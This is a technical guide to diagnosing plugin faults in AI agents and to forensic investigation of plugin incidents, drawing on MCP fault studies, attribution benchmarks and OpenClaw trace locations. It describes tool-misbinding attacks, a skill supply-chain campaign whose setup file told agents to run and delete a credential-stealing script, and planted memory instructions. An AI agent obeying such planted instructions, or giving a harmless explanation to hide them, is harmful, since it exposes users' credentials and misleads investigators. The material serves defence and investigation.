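| Model | It overlooked the three invoices in the tool's reply |
| Plugin code | The search function fails on the name "Meyer_GmbH" and returns an empty list |
| Plugin instructions | SKILL.md tells the agent to search only the current month |
| Outside content | An email that the plugin fetched falsely claims the invoices are paid |
| Agent host | The host cut the tool's reply short before passing it to the model |
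| User's configuration | The user pointed the plugin at last year's accounts |

*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) describes a real code fault of this kind. A note-taking server returned nothing when searched for addresses with underscores, although matching notes existed. The same search with hyphens worked.

Faults in different components can produce similar symptoms. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) sorts 407 reported faults by where they arose or could best be repaired. The server's setup accounted for 27%, its handling of tools for 32% and its connection to the host for 29%. For example, a missing software package is a server fault if the server can't start, a tool fault if only one tool fails to load, and a host fault if the host launches the server in the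 wrong environment. The study covers only faults in server code and its setup, so it doesn't show how often the model is the cause.

The investigator should copy the original records before testing anything, and then work through five steps:

1. Establish which plugin handled the call.
2. Find the first wrong step in the trace.
3. Compare the versions in use with those from the last correct run.
4. Rerun the task without the plugin.
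5. Test the remaining explanations one at a time.

### Which plugin handled the call

MCP requires tool names to be unique only within one server, so two servers can both offer a tool called "search". An investigator who relies on the tool's name to identify which plugin ran may blame the wrong publisher.

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, measured how easily an attacker can cause this confusion, which they call tool-provider misbinding. They connected a client to a legitimate server, whose tool fetched and stored a dataset, and to an attacker's server. The attacker could not touch the legitimate server, the model or the network, and controlled only its own tool. The researchers varied three properties of that tool:

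- The name was either unrelated or identical to the legitimate one.
- The description was unrelated, copied, or reworded to add claims of authority such as "enterprise-approved".
- The arguments it accepted were either compatible with the task or not.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions. In each condition, five models received ten wordings of the same request five times each, so there were 50 trials per model per condition and 3,000 in total. For five of the conditions, the table shows how often the model chose the attacker's tool and, in brackets, how often it asked the user instead.

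| Attacker's tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, unrelated description, incompatible arguments | 2% | 0% (2%) | 0% (20%) | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, copied description, incompatible arguments | 0% | 0% (22%) | 0% (46%) | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, copied description, compatible arguments | 100% | 6% (94%) | 84% (16%) | 100% | 100% |
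| Same name, claims of authority, compatible arguments | 96% | 26% (74%) | 70% (30%) | 100% | 100% |
| Different name, claims of authority, compatible arguments | 4% | 0% (22%) | 42% (56%) | 20% | 50% |

An identical name alone had little effect, but when the description and arguments also matched, no model chose the legitimate tool in any of the 250 trials. Three models always chose the attacker's tool, even though half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. Matching labels alone should have produced a more even split, so another factor, perhaps the order in which the client listed the tools, may have influenced the choice.

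These rates come from one task and a deliberate attack, so they don't predict how often misbinding happens in ordinary use. They also depend on the wording. With five other unrelated names, GPT-5.4's rate in the last row averaged 25% instead of 4%.

Anbiaee and colleagues used the server identifier in their log to tell the two tools apart afterwards. An investigator should do the same, then match the identifier to a plugin digest or a server address. For a skill, the equivalent is the path and digest of the script or SKILL.md file that the agent used. If the host recorded only the tool's name and two installed plugins offer that tool, the investigator can't rule out either plugin.

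### The first wrong step

The user in the invoice example notices the error in the agent's answer, but the trace contains earlier steps:

1. The model asks the tool for "Meyer_GmbH".
2. The tool returns an empty list and reports success.
3. The model tells the user that nothing is unpaid.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error confuses detecting a fault with explaining it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes the "final failure symptom" (here, the answer in step 3) from the decisive step that led to it.

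Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give the decisive step an exact definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ(i,t) be the same run with the action of component i at step t replaced by a correct one, and with the later steps adjusted to follow from it. The error at (i,t) is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest is treated as the cause. In the example, a correct list in step 2 would have led to a correct answer. Whether step 1 was already wrong depends on the tool's documentation. If the documentation allows underscores, the plugin's code is at fault, and if it requires hyphens, the model made the mistake. The reported success doesn't prove that the tool worked, because Owotogbe and colleagues also found servers that returned a success message after their tool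 had failed.

Another definition of the cause can identify a different component. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a second agent was supposed to check the answer against the accounts and missed the error, that agent would be at fault, because the run was still recoverable until then. The plugin still needs repair, so a useful diagnosis identifies both the origin of the error and the check that failed. *ASCon* (2026) allows for this by assigning a failure to several components, each with its own faulty steps and types of error.

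### Automatic fault attribution

Finding the decisive step by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues needed about 84 hours of expert work for 184 failures, or almost half an hour each, and the experts were unsure about 15–30% of their first answers. Researchers therefore test whether language models can do it.

Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark Who&When for this purpose. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task: finding and classifying every error in a trace. Chen and colleagues' TraceElephant, like Who&When, tests whether a method can find the single decisive step, but it supplies fuller records.

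| Benchmark | Material | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (2025) | 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems | Name the responsible agent and the decisive step | 53.5% of agents, 14.2% of steps |
| TRAIL (2025) | 148 traces with 841 errors | Locate and classify every error | About 11% joint accuracy for location and type |
| TraceElephant (2026) | 220 failures from three systems | Name the responsible component and the decisive step | 66.7% of components, 33.3% of steps |

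The two Who&When figures come from different methods, both using GPT-4o. The model was best at finding the agent when given the whole log at once, and best at finding the step when it went through the log step by step. Even 14.2% overstates how well the methods work, because some of the logs have ten steps or fewer, and random guessing finds the right step in 19% of those. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

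Length was also a problem in TRAIL. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 18% on traces of research tasks but only 5% on programming traces, which averaged more than 600,000 tokens. Both benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

TraceElephant's scores are higher in large part because its records are more complete. Who&When includes each agent's outputs but not all of its inputs. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and system descriptions from their own traces, accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the faulty component and from 30% to 17% in identifying the faulty step. For plugin records, this means that a digest of a tool's reply is enough to detect tampering, but an investigator diagnosing a fault also needs the reply itself and the context that the model received.

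The best method on TraceElephant used an agent that searched the trace, proposed a decisive step and reran the system from that point with a change. The reruns raised step accuracy from 30.3% with search alone to 33.3%, or six more correct answers out of 220. Without access to the task's correct answer, the method found 27.6% of the decisive steps. Human experts agreed only moderately on the decisive step in their first round, so some answers scored as wrong may be defensible readings of the trace.

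Other researchers are trying to make attribution more efficient or more structured. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores each step with a small model that generates no text. It reports better step accuracy on Who&When than methods based on language models, in 79% less time than the fastest of them. *DCFA* (2026) maps how the steps depend on each other, then examines individual chains. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) avoids training on expert labels for each step, which it describes as costly and often ambiguous.

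### What the benchmarks mean for plugins

Of the three systems in TraceElephant, SWE-Agent is the closest match to an agent with plugins because it is a single agent that works through tools. The best method found the responsible component in 64% of SWE-Agent's 44 failures and the decisive step in 34%, about the same as for the multi-agent systems. This suggests that the difficulty of diagnosis doesn't come only from having many agents.

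TRAIL's mix of faults is less representative. Deshpande and colleagues' error types include wrong tool definitions, missing access keys and failed service calls, but such execution errors were rare in their traces. Formatting mistakes and ignored instructions made up 42% of all errors. Taraghi and colleagues found that most reported MCP server faults were setup and connection problems, so a method that does well on TRAIL could still be poor at diagnosing the faults that plugin users meet most often.

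The benchmarks also record ordinary failures, in which no component tries to mislead the investigator. A malicious plugin, however, can return a plausible reply and do its damage in a process that the trace doesn't cover. Finding the right component is easier than finding the right call. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can identify the correct agent but pick the wrong step among the many it took.

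At these error rates, automatic attribution is useful for choosing where to look first. It is more reliable across many failures than for a single one. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system, even though they often got individual cases wrong. A company with hundreds of failed runs could use the same approach to choose which plugin to inspect more closely.

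### Comparing versions

The investigator next lists every change between the last correct run and the first faulty one, including any to the plugin's files, its dependencies, the tool descriptions, the model, the host and the settings. Of the 49 dependency faults that Taraghi and colleagues found in server setups, eight came from breaking changes in newer software. In six others, developers had pinned an older version to avoid a fault that an update had introduced.

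If the plugin had 16 releases in that period, the investigator can test the middle one, discard half the candidates and repeat. Four rounds are enough to find the release where the fault first appeared.

A fault that appears on the day of a plugin update may have another cause, such as a change the provider made to the model in the same week. To check, the investigator can run the old plugin with the current model. If the fault disappears, the update is involved, though the new code may be correct and only expose an old fault in the host. An unchanged digest doesn't rule out the plugin, since a web page it reads or a remote server it uses could have changed.

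### Rerunning without the plugin

Agents don't behave the same way every time, so one correct run without the plugin means little. Suppose the fault appears in 30% of runs, and the investigator removes the plugin and sees ten correct runs in a row. If the plugin is irrelevant, each run still has a 70% chance of being correct, and the chance of ten in a row is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, or 2.8%

This is fairly strong evidence against the plugin, but it doesn't mean the plugin is guilty with 97.2% probability. Suppose 20 plugins were equally suspicious at the start, exactly one of them is the cause, and removing that one always stops the fault. After ten correct runs, the probability that the removed plugin was the cause is

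0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028) ≈ 65%

If the investigator removes each of the 20 plugins in turn for ten runs, there is a 42% chance that at least one of the 19 plugins that did not cause the fault will appear to have caused it. Repeating the test for any plugin that appears to be the cause would reveal most of these false positives.

The calculation also assumes that the 30% is accurate. If it comes from three faults in only ten runs, the true rate could easily be 10%, and ten correct runs would then occur by chance 35% of the time. It is safer to compare the two groups directly. If the plugin is irrelevant, the three faults could have fallen anywhere in the 20 runs, and the chance that all three fell in the ten runs with the plugin is

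10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 ≈ 10.5%

Rare faults need many more runs. The table gives the number of consecutive correct runs needed to bring the probability of coincidence below 5%, assuming the fault rate is known.

| Fault rate with the plugin | Correct runs needed without it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

Even a convincing removal test shows only that the fault needs the plugin to be present. Owotogbe and colleagues describe a gateway with two logging add-ons. The user had set one to leave response texts out of its log, but the texts appeared anyway because the other had the opposite setting and the two shared code. Removing the second add-on would probably have stopped the fault, even though that add-on was following its settings correctly and the defect was in the shared code.

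Removing a plugin can also change the task. Without the search tool, the agent may ask the user for the invoices and never reach the step that failed. A better test replaces the tool with a simple substitute that returns the correct list, so the rest of the run stays as similar as possible.

### When the model or a remote service has changed

A rerun can also implicate the wrong component, or wrongly rule one out, because something outside the test has changed. Suppose the bookkeeping plugin uses a remote service that failed on Monday, and its operator repaired it that night. On Tuesday, the investigator removes the plugin and gets ten correct runs. Removing the plugin seems to have fixed the fault, but the plugin would have worked on Tuesday too. The same mistake can happen if the provider replaces the model behind a general model name, or if someone pays the invoices before the rerun.

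Investigators can account for changing conditions by alternating runs with and without the plugin during the same period. If the fault still appears only with the plugin, the comparison is sound. If it appears in neither group, conditions have changed and the test can't show whether the plugin played a role.

The host can also replay the remote service's recorded replies to keep them constant. This works only while the agent sends the same requests as before, because the recording contains no replies to new ones. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the investigator can't recreate the original conditions and has to rely on the trace. Reruns should also use test accounts, because rerunning a faulty payment on a live account could repeat it.

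### Testing the remaining explanations

To separate the explanations that are left, the investigator changes one component and keeps the others fixed. For the unpaid invoices, the tests could look like this:

| Suspect | Test | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin code | Send the tool the same arguments without involving a model | The list is still empty |
| Agent host | Compare the tool's raw reply with the text that reached the model | The invoices are missing only from the text |
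| Model | Give the recorded context to a different model | The other model finds the invoices |
| Plugin instructions | Delete the sentence about the current month | The agent finds the older invoices |
| Outside content | Replace the email with a neutral one | The agent reports the invoices as unpaid |
| User's configuration | Point the plugin at this year's accounts | The invoices appear |

The code and host tests come first because they don't depend on the model's choices, so one or two attempts are usually enough. The other tests need repeated runs. If the fault is a data leak, replaying the call under germline execution may prove that the plugin's code used data it should have ignored.

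Tests may show that more than one change would prevent the same fault. A false claim in an email causes harm only if the plugin fetches the email and the model accepts the claim, so the error would not occur with a neutral email or with a model that rejected the claim. The investigator then has to decide which repair will last. Changing the model may solve this case, but the plugin would still pass unchecked claims to the next model.

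### Telling a defect from malice

These tests can locate the harmful code or text, but they can't establish why someone wrote it. An attacker may make a deliberate change look like an unintended defect. To tell the two apart, investigators need evidence that would be much more likely under one explanation than the other.

A typing error is unlikely to explain why the bookkeeping skill paid €480 to a fraudster's account. European account numbers contain two check digits, and a random wrong number passes the check only about once in 97 attempts. A developer might still have left a test account in the code, so the investigator should find out who owns the account and when its number first appeared in the plugin's source code.

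| Evidence | Points towards a defect | Points towards malice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Errors harm people at random | Money or data goes to one party |
| Visibility | The code is readable and its errors appear in logs | The code is disguised, or instructions tell the agent to keep quiet |
| Trigger | The fault depends on an ordinary difference, such as the operating system | The code checks whether someone is testing it |
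| Source | The fault is in the public source and its history | The fault is only in the released package |
| Other plugins | Similar errors appear in unrelated projects that share a library | The same hidden address appears under several accounts |
| Publisher's response | The publisher explains the fault and repairs it | The publisher uploads the same code under a new name |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. A fault that appears on only some machines may be an innocent platform fault, and 14 of the 21 platform faults that Taraghi and colleagues found affected Windows. Misbinding can also be innocent, because two honest developers can both call a tool "search", and a copied description may come from an openly declared copy of the same project. A copied description with false claims of official approval is harder to explain innocently.

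Malicious code in a plugin doesn't establish who wrote it, because an intruder may have hijacked the publisher's account. The account's login records and the build history may reveal an intrusion, but the code host and the registry hold these records, so the investigator has to request them before those companies delete them.

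## Investigating an incident and recalling a plugin

Diagnosis can show that a plugin caused a theft, but a company that has to warn its customers or claim on its insurance needs a fuller account. An investigator has to establish what the user asked for, what instructions the plugin gave the agent, what the agent did, what data left, and which other machines are affected. The investigator can often establish the first three from the agent's files. Establishing what data left usually requires network records, because a malicious script is unlikely to report its theft to the agent, and finding the other affected machines usually requires a list of the plugins on every machine.

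### The order of work

Two documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) apply here. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) sets out what a response should achieve. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, from 2006, divides the forensic work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. For a machine with an agent on it, their advice leads to roughly this order:

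1. Cut the machine's network connection but leave the machine switched on.
2. Suspend the agent and save the data that would disappear soonest, such as the contents of memory, the list of running processes and temporary logs.
3. Copy the disk, compute a digest of the original and one of the copy, and confirm that they match.
4. Request records from outside companies, such as the model provider, the messaging service and the registry.
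5. Reconstruct the events from the copies.
6. Search other machines for the same signs.
7. Report the findings, including what remains unknown.

Investigators should start searching other machines as soon as they have something to search for. NIST warns that if they skip this search or do it superficially, the incident can continue elsewhere unnoticed.

Restarting an agent that is behaving strangely can destroy evidence. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours whenever it starts. It keeps its logs in the system's temporary folder, which some Linux systems, including Debian 13 by default, hold in memory. On those systems, switching the machine off erases all the logs.

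If the evidence may go to court, investigators also need a chain of custody, which is a log of everyone who held the evidence, what they did with it and when. They store the original securely and work only on copies. Matching digests prove that a copy was identical to the original disk when it was made, but not that nobody had tampered with the disk before then.

NIST accepts that not every incident needs formal custody, since most malware cases never lead to prosecution. The older guide recommends preserving evidence when the need is unclear. That is the better rule for plugins, because investigators often can't tell at the start whether they have a defect or a crime.

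The international standard for this early stage is ISO/IEC 27037, which covers finding, collecting and preserving digital evidence. According to ISO27001security's independent guide, *ISO/IEC 27037*, the standard dates from 2012 and applies to traditional computers and networks, not to cloud computing. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 27042, covers analysis. BSI, the British standards body, lists its own edition, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), as current but under review.

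The lack of cloud guidance matters because an agent's model usually runs on the provider's computers. Getting records from another company can be slow, and NIST notes that an internet provider typically requires a court order. But a third party may still hold usage data after the original owner has deleted it. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in its catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave from design to use, and advises investigators to look at every stage of a system's life, wherever the crime seems to have happened. For a plugin, this includes the publisher's version history, which may show when a harmful line first appeared.

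### What OpenClaw leaves on the disk

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) present what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They read OpenClaw's source code to find where it might store data, then installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a Debian 13 virtual machine and compared disk images taken before and after each action.

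Their first image, q₀, recorded the clean machine. They then carried out one action, such as installing OpenClaw, sending it a voice message or adding a calendar event, and saved another image, q₁. Software compared the two images and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, contents or timestamps. The researchers filtered out changes the operating system makes by itself, opened the remaining files and compared their contents with what they had typed. They repeated this for each action to connect particular files with particular behaviour.

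Most of the traces were in a hidden folder called .openclaw in the user's home directory. The table gives locations within that folder, except for the logs.

| Location | Contents | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| agents/{id}/sessions/*.jsonl | Full session transcripts | Requests, tool calls, results and recorded reasoning |
| agents/{id}/sessions/sessions.json | Index of sessions, with models, channels and skills | Which skills the agent could use, and where they were |
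| openclaw.json and its backups | Current and earlier settings | What the agent had permission to do at the time |
| workspace/*.md | Persona, user profile and long-term memory | Standing instructions to the agent |
| workspace/skills/ | The agent's own skills | The text and scripts of a suspect skill |
| workspace/memory/ and memory/*.sqlite | Daily notes and a search index | What the agent may have known |
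| credentials/ and auth-profiles.json | Logins for messaging services and model providers | What a thief could have taken |
| media/inbound/ | Files and voice notes from the user | Attachments that belong to a request |
| cron/ | Scheduled tasks and a history of their runs | Actions without a fresh request |
| subagents/runs.json | Tasks handed to temporary helper agents | Who started a helper, and why |
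| /tmp/openclaw/*.log | Runtime events | A check on the transcripts |

The session transcripts contain the most information. Each line is an entry with its own identifier and that of its parent entry, so investigators can put the conversation in order. Each tool call also has an identifier, which appears again in the entry for its result. For a shell command, the result may include how long it ran and whether it reported an error. If the user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index but keeps the transcript, adding "deleted" and the time to its filename.

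With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final text to the user, while the transcript also includes the tool calls and reasoning. An investigator therefore can't assume that a user knew about a command just because it's in the transcript. When the main agent starts a helper agent, the helper's transcript also labels the main agent's instructions as coming from the user, so an investigator has to trace the helper back to its parent session before blaming a person for the request.

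The runtime logs provide a partial check on the transcript. They record the start and end of tool calls under the same identifiers as the transcript, so a call that appears only in a log suggests that somebody edited the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert published a tool that compares the two and merges the sources into one timeline.

The files are less helpful for showing what information the agent had at an earlier moment, because OpenClaw doesn't keep the exact text it sent to the model. If the agent changed a memory file with its own tools, the transcript contains the edit, and an investigator can work backwards to an older version. The transcript doesn't record edits made by the user in a text editor or by a plugin's script. The index records the path of a skill's SKILL.md file, which doesn't identify the version that was there at the time.

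The study covers one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system, so investigators should confirm the locations of the traces for the version they find. The study leaves out memory and network traffic, and doesn't test how long the traces last.

### The five planes

Gruber and Hilgert sort the traces into five groups, or "planes", that an investigator of any agent could use as a checklist. They checked whether the groups fit other software by comparing them with published lists of traces from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents, and from the ChatGPT mobile app.

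| Plane | OpenClaw | AutoGen | ChatGPT mobile app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition: how the agent thinks | Recorded reasoning and model changes | Nothing recovered | No reasoning stored on the phone |
| Identity and configuration: what it is and could do | Settings, persona files, access keys | Agent definitions and settings in source code | Account details, preferences, custom instructions |
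| Knowledge and recall: what it knows | Memory files and search index | Conversation context in memory only, lost afterwards | Saved chat history |
| Communication: what goes in and out | Messages and attachments from several channels | Encrypted network traffic | Chats, voice recordings, uploaded files |
| Actions and effects: what it did | Tool calls, scheduled tasks, delegated tasks | Nothing recovered | Almost nothing beyond the chat |

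All the AI-specific traces on the two lists fit into the five groups. This supports the grouping less than it might seem, because the groups are broad and the comparison relies on other people's publications rather than a new examination of either system. AutoGen and ChatGPT also had almost no traces in the reasoning and action planes, which matter most for an agent. So far, the evidence for those two planes comes only from OpenClaw.

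The ChatGPT app doesn't act on the phone, so the lack of action records is unsurprising. AutoGen does run agents, but its developers had deprecated its runtime logging, and the earlier study of it didn't look for reasoning or structured action records. Gruber and Hilgert argue that a checklist would have made that omission obvious.

### Why the same request can leave different traces

In ordinary forensics, an examiner can often repeat an action on a test machine and expect the same files to appear, but not with OpenClaw. When Gruber and Hilgert asked it for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes wrote a line in HEARTBEAT.md, a file of things to check periodically. They fixed every condition they could control and still couldn't get identical behaviour.

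They give three reasons why results vary from run to run. The model chooses its words and tools partly at random. The text it receives also varies, since OpenClaw assembles it from memory and workspace files that keep changing. And outside services may respond differently each time. The variation affects what the model produces, such as its reasoning, choice of tools and notes to itself, but folders, settings and stored logins stayed the same across runs.

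An empty folder of scheduled tasks therefore doesn't prove that nobody asked for a reminder, and a harmless rerun doesn't clear a suspect plugin. A rerun can help investigators learn what a plugin can do, but they need evidence from the original machine and outside records to establish what it did.

### What recorded reasoning can prove

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and OpenClaw saves whatever the provider returns. Providers of current flagship models such as Claude and Gemini return a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version, which the investigator can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative and comprehensive, but they may not be accurate. They cite tests by AI companies and independent researchers in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers.

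Suppose a summary reads, "The setup guide requires this script, so I will run it." If the transcript is genuine, the summary proves that the provider returned this sentence before the agent ran the script. It is also good evidence that the model had seen the guide, especially if the transcript contains the call that opened it. But it doesn't prove that the agent ran the script because of the guide. An old instruction in the agent's memory could have led it to run the script without appearing in the summary, and a malicious skill can contain an instruction to give a harmless explanation.

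The summary provides even less information about people. It may describe the model's interpretation of what the user wanted, while the user's own words are in the message above it. Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous request, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. The last category is necessary because even a complete set of inputs may not lead to a single explanation.

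### Reconstructing a credential theft

An invented case shows how an investigator might use these traces. On Tuesday at 09:12, an employee asks OpenClaw over Telegram to export last month's invoices. The agent uses a skill whose setup file contains instructions to download a script, run it and delete it. The employee notices that the agent is slow and restarts it on Thursday. On Friday, the company's cloud provider reports a login from an unknown address with the employee's access key.

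The script ran with the employee's permissions, so it could have edited the transcript. An inference is therefore "established" only if a source outside the machine confirms it. It is "probable" if it fits the evidence and other explanations are less likely, and "unknown" if the evidence is inconclusive.

| Inference | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's account requested an export | The message is in the transcript and in the Telegram chat | Established |
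| The skill told the agent to run a script | The setup file's text is in the transcript and in the registry's archived copy | Established |
| The agent contacted the script's address at 09:14 | The transcript contains the command, and the company's firewall recorded the connection | Established |
| The script ran | The command's result reports no error | Probable |
| The agent ran it because of the setup file | The agent had just opened the file, and the reasoning summary mentions it | Probable |
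| The employee saw the command | Nothing records what the phone displayed | Unknown |
| The script read the cloud key | A security company's copy of a script from the same address reads that file | Probable |
| The key left the machine | The firewall recorded an upload at 09:14, and a stranger later used the key | Probable |
| Other data left too | The upload was encrypted, so only its size is available | Unknown |
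| A second machine ran the script | It has the same skill, and it contacted the same address | Probable |

The attacker's server may have sent different scripts to different victims, so the security company's copy doesn't prove what the deleted script did. If the investigator can recover the deleted script from the disk copy, its code will show whether it was built to read the key. The stranger could also have found the key in an earlier leak, but that is unlikely if the employee created the key on Monday and never stored it elsewhere.

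The employee restarted OpenClaw on Thursday, which triggered the deletion of Tuesday's log. The log can't be replaced, and without it investigators can't compare every tool call with the transcript. Signed evidence records stored outside the machine would have avoided this.

A court may need the theft of the key to be "established", but the company should replace the key without waiting for that. It should also replace the employee's other credentials, because it is unknown whether they were stolen.

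### The skills.sh campaign

The invented theft resembles a real campaign on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. In August 2026, security researchers at Zenity described an attacker who had imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to a GitHub account called karli-paperclip.

On 2 July, the attacker registered a lookalike domain with an extra "p", created a GitHub organisation with a similar name and copied Paperclip's entire repository into it. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July. They were harmless at first and collected installs under the same names the attacker later used to deliver the attack. On 11 July, the attacker added an identical setup file in seven places. That day the skills were eighth on the registry's trending list, with 46,600 installs in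 total.

The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. They sent the agent to the setup file only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so a reviewer who read SKILL.md alone would have missed the command. The setup file listed the attacker's repository as the only supported source and steered the agent away from the real package. It then had the agent fetch a script from an address disguised as a health check, run it and delete it. The script looked for SSH keys, cloud logins, package registry tokens and similar secrets in 127 places on a Mac or Linux machine, or 108 on Windows, and sent what it found to the attacker.

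The attacker also published two packages on PyPI, on 13 and 20 July. Researchers reported the first in under two hours and the second in under one. The malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days. Much of the difference is probably due to the monitoring that package registries have built up over many years of attacks.

By 2 August, the install counters for the skill family added up to more than 1.7 million. One person could account for several of these installs, because the counters don't identify separate users and many of the skills came from the same repository and referred to each other. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people lost credentials.

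#### Removal from the registry

Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. This stopped new installs from those sources but didn't remove the copies already on people's machines. Zenity Labs warns that the instructions may remain there, as well as in other repositories and catalogues that had copied them. TechRadar reports that users have to remove the skills themselves. Nobody has published a count of the machines that still have them.

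Finding out whether the script ran is harder than finding the skill, because the script deleted itself. Some versions left a small marker file so that they would run only once. One marker was called .tsbuildinfo, a name that programmers' tools also give to an ordinary file, so Zenity Labs advises looking for it together with signs that the malicious program ran or contacted the attacker's server. The marker can also mislead investigators, because if they rerun that version in the same folder, it detects the marker and does nothing.

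Zenity Labs published SHA-256 digests of the harmful files, including three versions of the setup file. As with ClawHavoc, a search for these digests can't find every version, because the attacker kept changing the files. On 30 July, shortly before the takedown, the attacker added a way to start the theft during package installation and switched one loader to a new server address.

Zenity Labs says to treat the agent and its machine as compromised if the loader or the stealer ran. If someone only installed or used an affected skill, the machine needs an investigation, and its owner should replace the credentials within reach unless they can rule out that the script ran.

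### Revocation lists and inventories

A revocation list names the plugins and versions that nobody should run. If agent hosts checked one before loading any plugin, they could act on such findings without waiting for every user to hear about them. The closest public equivalent in the campaign was the OSV database, which lists vulnerable and malicious packages. It had entries for both PyPI packages on the day PyPI first recorded them, yet PyPI counted downloads of both until 26 July. Some of those downloads may have come from scanners and researchers, but an entry can only protect users whose software checks the database.

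Zenity's timeline mentions no OSV entries for the skills. A package has a name and a version number that a database can list, whereas a skill may have neither a reliable version nor a single place of publication. An entry for a skill should therefore contain several identifiers:

- the digest of the whole folder, which matches exact copies under any name
- digests of the harmful files, which can find them inside a different skill
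- the publisher's account and repository, which cover versions nobody has examined yet
- the dates between which the skill was harmful
- instructions for users who have already run it

The host has to check the list at every start, since a check at installation would have passed the Paperclip skills on 5 July. It also needs a signed copy with an expiry date, as in TUF, so that it can detect an outdated list. If the host can't get a fresh copy, it must either stop loading plugins, which interrupts work, or keep loading them despite the risk. A reasonable compromise is to load only the plugins that have no access to secrets.

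The blocklist's operator needs evidence before adding a plugin, because a false entry would disable a legitimate plugin on every machine at once. The operator also needs an appeals process and a way to withdraw mistakes. Marking a plugin as malicious is better than deleting its page, because users can then find out what they installed. Unit 42 reports that ClawHub has marked some skills from earlier campaigns as malicious and deleted the pages of others. In either case, the registry should keep a locked copy for investigators.

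A list of bad plugins helps a company only if it knows which plugins it has. NIST recommends automatically updated inventories of software and services. For skills, the inventory should record each folder's digest, its source, the machine it was installed on, and the dates of installation and removal. The removal date matters because a skill may have stolen keys from the machine before it was removed.

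The inventory also has to cover project repositories. The attacker had put one of the seven setup files in a folder for Claude Code skills inside the Paperclip repository, so a programmer who copied the repository also copied that skill. An inventory based only on what people installed from skills.sh would have missed it.

Recall software should copy a plugin and record its digest before deleting it. Deleting the folder first destroys evidence that the investigator needs to reconstruct the incident.

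### Replacing stolen credentials

A stolen key still works after its owner deletes it from the compromised machine. The owner has to cancel the key at the service that issued it and create a new one, preferably from a different machine, because malware still running on the compromised one could steal the replacement. The owner should also end open sessions, which can outlast a password change at some services, and check the service's records for anything the thief did.

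Blocking the attacker's server isn't a substitute for replacing exposed credentials. OSV's *MAL-2026-11917* (2026) describes a malicious npm package, one of more than 400 affected by a worm in August 2026. The package sent stolen data through DNS and to GitHub repositories, and few software companies could block GitHub. The advisory tells anyone who installed an affected version with installation scripts enabled to treat the machine as compromised and replace every credential accessible from it.

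An agent makes this job larger because people connect it to so many services. With OpenClaw, the list starts with the keys for the model provider and the logins for Telegram and WhatsApp. The main settings file contains the Telegram token, and its automatic backups may hold older tokens. The agent may also have used keys that belong to other programs, such as those for SSH or cloud services. OX Security, which sells security software, warns that sensitive data can stay on the machine after OpenClaw is uninstalled, and that cancelling access on every connected service is much harder than most users expect.

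### Instructions left in the agent's memory

A plugin can also leave instructions that remain after the user deletes it. For example, a skill might add the line "Before each release, run the setup command again" to MEMORY.md. OpenClaw puts that file into the system prompt, so the model would still receive the instruction after the skill was gone. Lakera, a security company that tested OpenClaw in a laboratory, also describes MEMORY.md as context that persists across sessions.

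An investigator has to check several places:

| Place | Why a leftover would still work |
|---|---|
| MEMORY.md | OpenClaw adds it to the system prompt |
| Daily memory files | The agent has instructions to read the latest two when a session starts |
| AGENTS.md and SOUL.md | They define the agent's rules and character |
| HEARTBEAT.md | The agent carries out its tasks periodically |
| Scheduled tasks | They run without a new request |
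| Other skills | The deleted plugin may have edited them |
| Search index | It holds pieces of text from the memory files |

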